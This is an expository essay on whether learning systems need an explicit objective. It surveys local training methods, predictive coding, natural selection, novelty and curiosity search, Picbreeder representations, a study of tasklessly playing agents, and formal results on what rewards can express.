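Löwe, O'Connor and Veeling (2019), in *Putting An End to End-to-End*, trained a network without labels by giving each block its own loss. Their method, Greedy InfoMax, cuts an image into overlapping patches. Each block learns to pick out the representation of a patch lower in the same image from among 16 randomly chosen ones. With a 50-layer network in three blocks, a linear classifier reached 81.9% on STL-10, a set of small photographs. Training the whole network on one such loss gave 80.5%, but those runs varied by about three points, so the two methods were roughly equal. With labels, local training did worse than ordinary training (65.2%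 against 71.4%). *LoCo* (2020) later applied the same idea to SimCLR, a stronger method, and found that performance dropped significantly.

Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, from 2022, can treat every layer as a block. It runs the network on good data, such as an image with its correct label, and on bad data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer has a "goodness" G, for example the sum of its squared activities, and its loss is

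−log σ(G_good − θ) − log σ(θ − G_bad),

where σ is the S-shaped function used earlier and θ is a threshold. If θ = 2, a layer with a goodness of 2 for both kinds of data has a loss of 1.39, and one with a goodness of 3 for good data and 1 for bad data has a loss of 0.63. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes the result as a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, fitted one on top of another.

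Both methods replace the global loss with local ones. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, describe block-by-block training as minimising the sum of the local losses, but the updates don't follow that sum's gradient. Suppose the first block has one weight, a, with the loss ½(a − 1)², and the second has one weight, b, with the loss ½(ab − 2)². The update field is

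(a − 1, a(ab − 2)).

The update for b changes with a at a rate of 2ab − 2, but the update for a doesn't depend on b. No change of units can make these effects equal. Training still succeeds because a settles at 1 whatever b does, and b then settles at 2. This is like training in stages, except that all the stages run at once. Löwe and colleagues also tried running the stages one after another, which gave 79.8%.

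The later blocks learn from inputs that keep changing as the earlier ones learn. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, forward-forward training quickly brings the average layer loss to within a fixed distance of its minimum. Training stopped short of the minimum in the paper's small test model, but the theorem doesn't show that it must.

They also measured how much accuracy local training loses by grouping the layers of a 12-layer network into blocks and letting gradients flow only within each block. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.0% with twelve blocks to 78.7% with one, compared with 85.7% for ordinary training. Most of the gap between twelve blocks and ordinary training therefore came from stopping gradients between layers, and the rest came from other differences, including the forward-forward loss.

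### Local steps towards a global loss

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation can keep the global loss and estimate its gradient from local quantities. In a predictive coding network, the activity h_k of each layer can differ from what the layer below predicts, f_k(h_{k−1}). The network's energy is half the sum of the squared differences. Without a target, the energy is zero when every layer matches its prediction, and the network then behaves like an ordinary feedforward network.

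In equilibrium propagation, training adds a small multiple β of the output's loss to the energy and lets all the activities settle again. The output moves slightly towards the target, and this movement changes the activities in the layer below, then in each lower layer in turn. Each weight then changes to reduce the mismatch in its own layer.

A network with two weights, a and b, shows why this works. Let both weights and the input be 1, the target 2 and the loss half the squared error. The output is 1, and the exact slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −1. With β = 0.1, the activities settle with both mismatches at 0.083. Dividing the slopes of the energy by β gives estimates of −0.83 for a and −0.90 for b. With β = 0.01, the estimates are −0.98 and −0.99. A negative β pushes the output away from the target, and averaging the estimates for β = 0.1 and β = −0.1 gives −1.04 for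 a.

Researchers often train predictive coding networks by fixing the output at or near the target instead of nudging it. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) points out that these updates do not in general minimise any objective, even for very small changes to the output. The two approaches did about equally well on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories. On reduced ImageNet pictures, nudging did clearly better, but only with cross-entropy. Its advantage may therefore come from the freedom to choose a better loss, so the experiment doesn't show that lacking an objective is harmful in itself.

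### From 2018 to 2026

Bartunov and colleagues ran the first test of brain-inspired methods on full ImageNet. They tried feedback alignment, which sends the output error back through fixed random connections, and target propagation, which uses learned approximate inverses to give each layer a target activity. Both had done reasonably well on small images. On ImageNet, the best of them classified 6.9% of images correctly, compared with 28.6% for backpropagation in the same kind of network. The researchers thought better tuning might help and warned against concluding that target propagation could not work.

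Newer methods have done better. *LocalProp* (2026) combines local pretraining with local fine-tuning. *Hyperspherical Forward-Forward with Prototypical Representations* (2026) gives the forward-forward algorithm a separate prototype for each category. It reports that SoftHebb, a method based on Hebb's rule, still does about two points better on ImageNet. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the language result in *SOLO*.

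| Method | What it does with the global loss | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, 2018 | Sends its error back through random weights | ImageNet | 6.9% | 28.6% |
| Hyperspherical forward-forward | Replaces it with local losses | ImageNet | 25.7% | – |
| *LocalProp*, 50-layer network | Replaces it with local losses | ImageNet | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Equilibrium propagation, 10-layer network | Approximates its gradient | ImageNet | 66.2% | 67.7% |
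| SOLO, two blocks | Replaces it with local losses | Six language tests | 45.8% | 46.1% |

On ImageNet, the method that approximates the global gradient comes closest to backpropagation, but it may not work as well in deeper networks. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that standard predictive coding matches backpropagation in shallow networks but does badly in deeper ones, although several corrections nearly closed the gap in a 10-layer network. In *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding* (2026), an 18-layer network reached 55.9% on CIFAR-10 with standard predictive coding, 74.2% with an improved version, and 90.4% with backpropagation. *μPC* (2025) trained networks of more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks. It also analyses a case in which predictive coding effectively becomes backpropagation.

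SOLO bears more directly on general ability. Yin and colleagues trained language models of up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens, dividing each model's 24 layers into two or four blocks. Every block learns to predict the next token. Earlier methods gave each block its own output layer, but SOLO gives the lower blocks a read-only copy of the final block's output layer from the previous training step. The lower blocks therefore receive some information from the top of the network, but no gradient. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters and two blocks, sharing the output layer reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text from 22.73 to 22.29, while backpropagation reached 21.61.

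The near-equal accuracy in the table makes SOLO look slightly better than it is. On two of the six tests, both 2-billion-parameter models scored about as well as guessing, so those tests were unlikely to reveal a difference. SOLO's perplexity was slightly worse, at 21.57 compared with 20.93 for backpropagation.

SOLO's relative gap narrowed as the models grew, whereas Wu and colleagues found that the gap widened. Their local method had 1.20 times the perplexity of backpropagation in a 2-layer language model and 1.51 times in a 12-layer one. The number of separately trained blocks probably explains much of the difference between these results. If Wu and colleagues treated each layer as a block, as is usual for their method, the number of blocks rose from 2 to 12, while SOLO never used more than four. Moon and colleagues found that the gap more than doubled when they increased the number of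 blocks from two to four. In their models, the later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions, perhaps because the first block wasn't trained to produce features that the later ones could use.

SOLO therefore shows that a language model with some breadth does not need one gradient running through the whole network. But backpropagation still runs through 6 or 12 layers inside each block, and every block has the same explicit objective, next-token prediction.

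### Cost functions in brains

Löwe and colleagues were inspired by the observation that brains do not appear to optimise a global objective by backpropagating errors. However, they also cite Marblestone and colleagues, who propose that brains do optimise cost functions, which vary by region and age. For instance, a crude inborn detector of face-like patterns could provide the signal that trains an infant's visual system to recognise faces properly. In the framework of Richards and colleagues, this proposal concerns the objective functions and does not specify the learning rule.

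The evidence for particular cost functions is indirect. Löwe and colleagues mention recordings in which the activity of retinal cells carried information about their own future activity. This would fit a local objective of predicting what comes next, but what an eye sees changes gradually, so some of this information would be there without one.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether changes in synapses follow gradients. Richards and Kording argued in 2023 that any small change that improves performance must correlate with the gradient of performance, so research on useful changes in synapses has always been about gradients. This condition is weak because the change only has to point within 90 degrees of the steepest direction, as the spiral field's updates do for x² + y².

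Song and colleagues proposed in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2024 that neural activity first settles into the pattern that learning should produce, and synapses then change to make that pattern stable. Predictive coding networks behave this way when the target is imposed firmly. In their example, a bear expects to hear water and smell salmon when it sees a river, but one day an injured ear keeps it from hearing the water. Backpropagation would weaken connections that both expectations share, so the bear's expectation of smelling salmon would weaken too. If activity settles first, other connections can compensate and preserve that expectation.

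If such changes are small and reduce the error, they also meet Richards and Kording's condition. Testing whether synapses follow a gradient more closely than the condition requires would mean tracking many synapses at once and comparing their changes with the slope of a known cost function, but nobody yet knows which cost functions a brain has.

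## Can capability arise when nobody sets a target?

Natural selection produced whatever cost functions brains have, and nobody wrote an objective for natural selection. Organisms vary, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. Over billions of years this process produced human beings, the clearest known case of general capability, so it looks like a counterexample to the claim that intelligence needs an explicit objective. A common reply is that natural selection does have an objective, because it maximises fitness.

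### Does natural selection maximise fitness?

An organism's fitness is roughly the number of offspring it can expect to leave. In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his fundamental theorem of natural selection, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. For example, a population that reproduces by copying might have two types in equal numbers, one leaving one offspring each and the other leaving two. Mean fitness is then 1.5 and the variance is 0.25. In the next generation the second type makes up two thirds of the population, and mean fitness rises to 1.67. The increase of 0.17 is the variance divided by the mean. Because variance is never negative, mean fitness can never fall in this model. The negative of mean fitness is therefore a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never increases as the system evolves.

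In that example, each type's fitness stays the same whatever the others do. Suppose instead that a share c of the population cooperates, which helps everyone but leaves each cooperator with one fewer offspring. Cooperators have 1 + 2c offspring and cheats have 2 + 2c. When c is 0.5, cooperators have 2, cheats have 3, and the mean is 2.5, so cooperators make up 40% of the next generation. If each type's fitness had stayed the same, the mean would have risen to 2.6, as Fisher's theorem predicts. But with fewer cooperators, everyone gets less help, so cooperators have 1.8 offspring, cheats have 2.8, and the mean falls to 2.4. Selection keeps removing cooperators until mean fitness approaches 2, although a population of only cooperators would have a mean of 3.

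In 1972 George Price explained how the theorem can hold in such cases. It covers only the part of the change in average fitness that comes directly from selection, with everything else held fixed. Fisher assigned the rest to the environment, in which he included the other members of the population. On this reading the theorem holds very generally, but it doesn't imply that average fitness goes up.

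Sometimes there is no best type for selection to approach. Male side-blotched lizards in California come in three kinds. Orange-throated males take territory from blue-throated ones, blue-throated males guard their mates against yellow-throated ones, and yellow-throated males, which resemble females, sneak into the large territories of the orange-throated. A field study published in 1996 found that each kind became common and then declined in turn over six years, a cycle much like that of the agent that learned rock-paper-scissors by playing against itself.

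The biologist Alan Grafen has defended a different kind of maximisation. His Formal Darwinism project, begun in the late 1990s, tries to justify treating each organism as if it chose its behaviour to maximise its inclusive fitness, a measure that also counts effects on relatives. Grafen proved links between the equations for gene frequencies and the mathematics of optimal choice. For example, if every organism already behaves optimally, there is no alternative behaviour for selection to favour.

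Such a link describes an end point without showing that populations reach it. The sickle-cell gene protects people who carry one copy against malaria and makes people with two copies seriously ill. Suppose that carriers have a fitness of 1, people without the gene 0.9 and people with two copies 0. Selection then stops changing the gene's frequency when about 9% of the gene copies in the population are the sickle-cell version. At that point only about one newborn in six is a carrier, and selection cannot raise that share, because two carriers can also have children with two copies or none. The philosopher Jonathan Birch concluded in 2016 that neither Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's project establishes a general principle of maximisation. He thought it more promising to look for principles that hold under particular conditions.

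Natural selection has no written objective and, in general, no fixed function that it maximizes. But it is only indirectly relevant to deep learning, because it shaped animals that learn during their lives, perhaps by lowering cost functions that also evolved, rather than setting the strength of each connection in an adult brain. It also involved vast populations over billions of years, and most of its products, such as bacteria, thrive without anything like general intelligence.

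### Searching for novelty

Computer scientists have tried to search without a target, as natural selection does, but in far less time. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, argued that an objective function can prevent a search from reaching the objective. They call this deception and usually illustrate it with a maze that has dead ends close to the goal. A small neural network steers a simulated robot through the maze, and an evolutionary algorithm breeds the networks. If the algorithm rewards closeness to the goal, it breeds robots that end up against the wall nearest the goal. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that the search discards the robots it needs, because the way out of a dead end at first leads away from the goal.

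Novelty search replaces closeness with difference. It runs each network in the maze and records where the robot finishes. It then compares this position x with the finishing positions of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots. The novelty of x is its average distance to the k nearest of these, μ₁ to μ_k:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ).

The networks with the highest novelty become parents, and their offspring are copies with small random changes. Positions that are novel enough go into the archive, and the cycle repeats until a robot happens to reach the goal.

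Suppose k is 2, so a robot's novelty is its average distance from its two nearest neighbours. One robot finishes in a dead end close to the goal, 1 and 3 units from those neighbours, so its novelty is 2. Another drives down an empty corridor and finishes far from the goal, 10 and 14 units from its nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 12. A search for the goal would breed from the first robot, while novelty search breeds from the second.

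In the harder of the two original mazes, novelty search reached the goal in 39 of 40 runs. Objective-based search, which rewards closeness to the goal, succeeded in 3 runs, and choosing parents at random succeeded in 4, so the objective gave no better guidance than chance. In the easier maze, novelty search and objective-based search both usually worked, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Novelty search also did better in later tests. In the most deceptive maze of *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), it succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and objective-based search in none. Surprise search, which rewards behaviour that departs from recent trends, succeeded in 67.

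Novelty search suits these mazes because a robot's finishing position is only two numbers and the walls limit how many different positions there are, so a search that keeps spreading out will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could keep finding new positions forever by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search seldom succeeded. The robots also learned only to get through a maze, which is far from general capability.

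### Archives and problems that breed

Later methods keep the archive but also select for quality. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, divides the possible behaviours into a grid and stores the best solution found so far in each cell. It picks a stored solution at random, changes it slightly and tests the result. It then stores the new version in the cell that matches its behaviour if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

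In a 2015 experiment, MAP-Elites searched for gaits for a six-legged robot. The grid described how much each leg touched the ground, and the score was walking speed. The final archive held about 13,000 gaits. A gait that hardly uses one leg may be slower than the best one, so an ordinary search would discard it, but it becomes useful when that leg breaks. In under two minutes, the damaged robot found a way to walk by trying gaits from the archive. MAP-Elites still had an explicit objective here, speed, which it applied separately in every cell.

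POET, an algorithm from 2019, evolves the problems as well as the solutions. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley started it with one flat landscape and one network that controlled a two-legged walker. The algorithm repeatedly changes the landscapes by adding gaps, stumps and rough ground. It keeps only new landscapes that are neither too easy nor too hard for the existing walkers, and it gives priority to those unlike earlier ones. Each walker trains on its own landscape, and the algorithm regularly tests whether a walker from another landscape would do better there.

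One walker had learned to shuffle along flat ground with a bent knee. POET moved a copy of it to a landscape with stumps, where it had to stand up to get over them. The copy then returned to flat ground and replaced the original, walking upright and faster. POET solved landscapes that the same training method could not solve from scratch, but it solved none of the hardest ones when the researchers switched these transfers off. Nobody had chosen those landscapes as targets, but people wrote the reward for walking forwards and the rules for making landscapes. XLand's designers later did much the same for a larger range of tasks.

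### Agents trained by curiosity alone

In 2018 Yuri Burda, Harri Edwards and colleagues removed the task reward from 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. As an agent played, a second network predicted what the agent would see next, using a compressed description of the screen. The agent's only reward was the size of the prediction error, so it learned to seek out situations that the second network could not yet predict. Once the network had learned to predict a situation, the agent no longer got a reward for reaching it.

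The curious agents were rewarded for reaching situations that were hard to predict, not for scoring points, yet the best of them outscored random play in roughly three quarters of the Atari games. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, each new arrangement of bricks was hard to predict, so keeping the ball in play earned a reward. Losing the last life brought back the full wall, which was easy to predict by then and so earned little. In Super Mario Bros., a curious agent reached 11 levels.

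This success is partly due to how people design games. Progress in a game usually reveals something new, so novelty and score tend to rise together. Burda and colleagues added a source of novelty unrelated to progress by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent a remote control. The unpredictable channel changes drastically slowed its exploration. Beating random play is also a low standard. The Atari systems that did best in the following years, such as DeepMind's Agent57 in 2020, combined curiosity with the game's score.

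### Two networks that draw the same skull

The absence of a target might also affect how a network works inside. The evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents of the next generation. Each image came from its own small network, which turned each pixel's coordinates into a colour. The breeding algorithm, NEAT, started with very simple networks and occasionally added units and connections. Users had no assigned target picture and could change direction whenever they saw something interesting.

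In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rearranged it into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random starting weights, to reproduce the skull, and the two images look the same.

Since the inputs are only pixel positions, each unit's activity can be displayed as a picture. In the Picbreeder network these pictures are mostly symmetrical from the early layers onwards, and different units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network they are irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens the mouth and changing another makes an eye wink, while changing single weights in the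 trained network distorts the image incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the Picbreeder network's organisation a unified factored representation and the trained network's a fractured entangled representation.

Networks with different structures can produce the same outputs, such as a V-shaped graph. One network might compute k·|x|, and another a·max(x, 0) + b·max(−x, 0). If k, a and b are all 1, the outputs are identical. Raising k to 1.2 makes both sides of the V steeper, but raising a to 1.2 steepens only the right side. The second network has no single weight that controls both sides, so it has to learn any change to the V separately for each side.

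Both networks in the skull experiment give the right answer for every input they will ever receive, so the experiment does not show that the Picbreeder network is more capable. The networks differ in how well they would adapt, and the detailed comparisons cover only three images. Factors other than the absence of a target also differed. Picbreeder networks grew from simple beginnings, and people tend to select for symmetry because they like it. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets and produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that NEAT alone was not responsible. But that experiment both added a target and removed the human users, so it can't separate the effect of having no target from the effect of human taste.

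The evidence is thinner for language models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had a separate method for each group. They ran each question three times, and GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They acknowledge that more data might eventually unify such separate methods, but doubt this would help in fields where data are scarce.

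Two later papers test how much the difference matters in practice and whether gradient descent can remove it. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of an image or curve, first to produce a variation and then to restore the original. Picbreeder-style networks preserved the rest of the image or curve much better, provided that the variation suited their structure. Training new networks with an extra loss that copied this structure also reduced forgetting, but this required a well-organised network to copy from.

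Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, encouraged regularity without such a model. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's internal activity, and added a loss that penalised the first network when its activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular units. The method also helped a small transformer learn division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. In the median run, the transformer generalised to new problems after about a twelfth as many training steps as with weight decay alone, counting only the transformer's own steps. Sheppard and colleagues conclude that good representations may not require an open-ended search. If they are right, the skull network's fault came from a poor objective, and adding another objective can repair it.

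### Thirteen agents on an island

Another approach is to give an already capable system no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put thirteen copies of Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7, on a simulated island for thirty hours each. The island had hills, a high point called the Spire, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of their surroundings and could walk, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. Every hour the conversation and the island reset, and only the agent's files survived, including its notes on events and techniques. Whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to continue doing whatever it wanted.

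The agents climbed hills, built towers, arranged cubes into constellations, and invented versions of bowling and basketball. They also experimented, and most discovered that throwing the rock hard enough creates new cubes, a hidden feature the designers had built in. Six found that an object thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. The designers did not know about this effect, which an AI coding tool had added while writing the simulator.

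Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent four one-hour tests and compared it with copies whose notes were blank.

| Test | After thirty hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two; the most was 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the most was 6 |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
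| Build the tallest tower | Similar scores | Similar scores |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so the first test rewards agents that know about the rock. One inexperienced agent built two towers, concluded that this was the maximum, and began to explore the island. It discovered the trick by accident during the test and finished with at least five towers.

To check that the agents had learned through their notes, the researchers erased every mention of one technique from an agent's files and ran each test five times with and without it. Without its notes on the rock technique, one agent's average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores did not change. After losing its notes on throwing in mid-jump, another agent needed 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the Spire, but it got more objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back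 to placing them by hand. A third agent had wrongly noted that it should stack blocks by throwing them, and it built taller towers once that note was gone. These experiments give good evidence about how three agents used their notes, but three hand-picked cases can't show how often notes help or mislead.

The model's weights never changed, so all the learning took place in text files. The starting instructions also gave some direction by describing a character who is curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents with a much shorter prompt that left out this description, and saw no clear difference in the range of their activities. But these agents still had the note-taking files, with instructions to label untested ideas as hypotheses and to record what would confirm them, which already encourages experimenting. The paper doesn't report these agents'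 scores on the four tests.

Agents based on other models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, did far fewer kinds of things, even with the curious character. This suggests that the tendency to play depends on earlier training, which for all these models involved explicit objectives. Bowling and constellations come from human culture, and a model that had not learned to predict human text would have been very unlikely to reproduce them. The study is therefore evidence that a capable system can extend its abilities without an assigned task, but it isn't evidence that its original abilities could have arisen without objectives. It also doesn't show whether free play teaches more than instruction would, because no agents spent the thirty hours practising set tasks.

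### Novelty, curiosity and survival as objectives

Novelty search drops the goal but still has a written objective in the ordinary sense, because its designers wrote the formula for the novelty score ρ in advance and bred the networks that scored highest. Cloos and colleagues similarly argue that an engineered signal still defines progress in curiosity methods and POET. Even Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), who advocate open-ended learning, call exploration of this kind a "necessary objective" in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, where they argue that increasingly general intelligence requires an endless search for new challenges.

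Unlike a loss on labelled photographs, these objectives don't describe the ability that results. The formula for novelty includes nothing about the exit of the maze. The novelty of a given place also falls as robots finish near it. The corridor that earned the second robot a novelty of 12 would earn later robots only 2 once others had finished 1 and 3 units away. The curiosity reward changes during training too, because the predictor lowers the error that the agent tries to raise, much as the two networks in adversarial training push one quantity in opposite directions. A perfect predictor would leave the agent with no reward.

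The objection is weaker for survival. Nobody computes an organism's fitness to decide whether it may reproduce, and its fitness depends on which other organisms are present. In the example of the cheats, cooperators went from 2 offspring to 1.8 without changing themselves. Survival also explains little about intelligence, since bacteria survive too. Picbreeder is an intermediate case. Its users chose every parent, so selection followed human preferences, but no formula expressed these preferences and users could revise them at every step.

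In the engineered cases, designers exert much of their influence by deciding what counts as different. Lehman and Stanley described a robot by where it finished, so exploring the maze was the easiest way to be novel. If they had described it by its wheel speeds, a robot could have kept being novel while spinning on the spot. Nobody has an equally simple description of behaviour that would make novelty lead to competence in broad abilities such as reasoning or conversation.

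## Can every learner be described as minimising something?

Nobody wrote a formula for natural selection or for the tastes of Picbreeder's users, but a theorist could still propose one afterwards. Some researchers go further and claim that a single kind of quantity describes all goals, all intelligence or even all life. If such a claim has real content, a capable system without an objective may be impossible. But we learn little from the claim about what intelligence requires if a suitable quantity exists for almost any process.

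### Three universal claims

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis (2004) is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one number, the reward, received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) combines this with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Together, they imply that solving reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. The paper adds that it might also be necessary, because a system that could achieve every kind of goal would have to maximise reward "at least implicitly". The word "implicitly" allows for systems whose designers never wrote a reward.

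"Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, claims that intelligence and its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. In one of its examples, a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception to tell dirty plates from clean ones, memory to find the utensils, and social skills to persuade children to make less mess. The paper claims that a simple reward in a rich enough environment would be sufficient for a capable learner to acquire such abilities. But "can be understood as" also suggests a way of describing every intelligent system, including those that learned in other ways. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) called the claim almost meaninglessly vague and objected that its supporting evidence was merely consistent with it.

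The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, from the mid-2000s, is broader still. An organism survives only by staying within a narrow range of conditions, so Friston argues that it must avoid observations that would be improbable for a creature of its kind. The surprise of an observation o is −log p(o), the same formula as a language model's loss on one token. Computing it exactly would mean considering every possible cause of o, so on this theory the organism instead minimises an upper bound, the free energy:

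F = −log p(o) + KL(q ‖ p(cause | o)).

Here q is the organism's current belief about the cause, and the KL divergence measures how far that belief is from the correct one. Suppose rain has a probability of 0.3, and the ground is wet 90% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time otherwise. Wet ground then has a probability of 0.34 and a surprise of 1.08. An animal that sees wet ground and gives rain a probability of 0.5 has a free energy of 1.29. Changing its belief to the correct 0.79 lowers this to 1.08. To lower its free energy further, the animal has to act, for instance by moving to dry ground, which has a surprise of 0.42.

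Friston claims that anything that persists must behave as if it minimised free energy. Behaving this way can't be sufficient for intelligence, because bacteria persist too. A well-known objection is that an animal could avoid surprise by staying in a dark, empty room. The usual reply is that such a room would be very surprising to an animal that expects to eat. This reply works, but it puts the animal's needs into p. If p can contain any preference, the principle rules out very little behaviour until someone specifies p. In 2018 Friston compared it to a principle of physics that nobody can falsify, and said that the empirical question is which systems conform to it.

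### When one reward is enough

Bowling and colleagues worked out what the reward hypothesis assumes about goals. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories (sequences of observations and actions) and between lotteries over histories. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can represent these preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, published in the 1940s.

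| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two lotteries compare as better, worse or equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same share of C does not change which is better |
| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B |
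| Temporal γ-indifference | A shared first step can weaken the preference between two continuations, but not reverse it |

When all five hold, the value of a history that begins with step t and continues as h is

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. The rewards are unique except for their scale, so doubling all of them changes nothing. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, therefore compare rewards to a notation. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour in the same way.

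Some sensible goals break these conditions. Suppose a delivery company wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while using at most 10 units of energy per day on average. Plan A delivers 10 parcels with 10 units and plan B delivers 12 with 12, so the company must prefer A. Now suppose it uses a third plan, which delivers 8 parcels with 8 units, on half of all days. Using A on the other days gives an average of 9 parcels and 9 units, while using B gives 10 parcels and 10 units. Both are within the limit, so the company now prefers B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that limits on averages can't always be turned into a reward.

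If only the fifth condition fails, the designer can still define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the value of the history so far. These rewards add up to the right total by construction. But computing them may require a complete memory of the past, and the designer must already know the value of every history.

### Two rooms and two buttons

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, found simple tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward, the usual kind, depends on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. Their clearest example has two states and two actions. The agent must take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which state.

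Suppose a robot alternates forever between a kitchen and a hall, pressing a red or a green button on each visit. It must use one colour in the kitchen and the other in the hall, but either arrangement is acceptable. K_r and K_g are the total discounted rewards it collects in the kitchen by always pressing red or always pressing green there, and H_r and H_g are the same totals for the hall.

| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable | Total reward |
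|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Green | Yes | K_r + H_g |
| Green | Red | Yes | K_g + H_r |
| Red | Red | No | K_r + H_r |
| Green | Green | No | K_g + H_g |

The two acceptable totals add up to K_r + K_g + H_r + H_g, and so do the two unacceptable ones. No choice of rewards can therefore make both acceptable policies score higher than both unacceptable ones. In Bowling and colleagues' terms, a first step reverses a later preference, because the better colour in the hall depends on the colour pressed in the kitchen.

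*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the general rule for which sets of policies a reward can make optimal. The designer must be able to list the acceptable actions for each state separately, and every policy that follows the lists must be acceptable. A reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly those policies optimal. The rule excludes "always go in the same direction", because a policy that mixes two directions would also follow the lists. It also means no such reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

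Abel and colleagues found that such failures also occur outside contrived cases. They drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They tested each set with an efficient algorithm that either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Nearly every kind of environment they tried had some inexpressible sets, and the share of these sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike.

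However, the difficulty disappears if the state includes the colour of the last button the robot pressed. A reward of 1 for pressing the other colour then expresses the task exactly. Later work by Abel and others generalises this fix. The theorem therefore applies to rewards combined with a particular description of the state, and a designer who can enlarge the state can express many more tasks.

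The result also has little bearing on intelligence, because a two-line program can press the right buttons even though the task is hard to reward. It refutes the idea that a Markov reward defined on the agent's given state can express every task. Silver and colleagues could accept this and still hold that some reward, in some environment, would be enough to produce general intelligence.

### Several rewards or one

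Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept reward maximisation as an account of intelligence but reject the idea that this reward can be a single number. An animal has to balance hunger, thirst, pain and the company of others, and a useful machine would face similar conflicts. Vamplew and colleagues think both need a vector of rewards, with one entry for each objective.

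Silver and colleagues anticipated this, writing that one reward can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can't reach every compromise. Among the three models with losses of (1, 5), (5, 1) and (3.5, 3.5), for example, no weighted sum selects the balanced one. Scoring each model by its larger loss does select it, and that score is also a single number. But such a score is harder to use for an agent's totals, because it doesn't generally break down into separate rewards for each step. The agent then needs to remember its totals so far, much as the robot needs to remember its last button.

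Vamplew and colleagues also point to strict priorities, which no single number can capture in general. Suppose safety always comes first and speed only breaks ties. A score of 1,000 × safety + speed usually gives the same ranking. But if one plan offers a 1 in 2,000 chance of an extra unit of safety and another offers a certain extra unit of speed, the second plan scores higher even though the strict ranking puts the first one ahead. A larger weight on safety makes such disagreements rarer but doesn't rule them out. Strict priorities violate continuity, though many people would think it unreasonable to give up every other benefit for a vanishingly small gain in safety.

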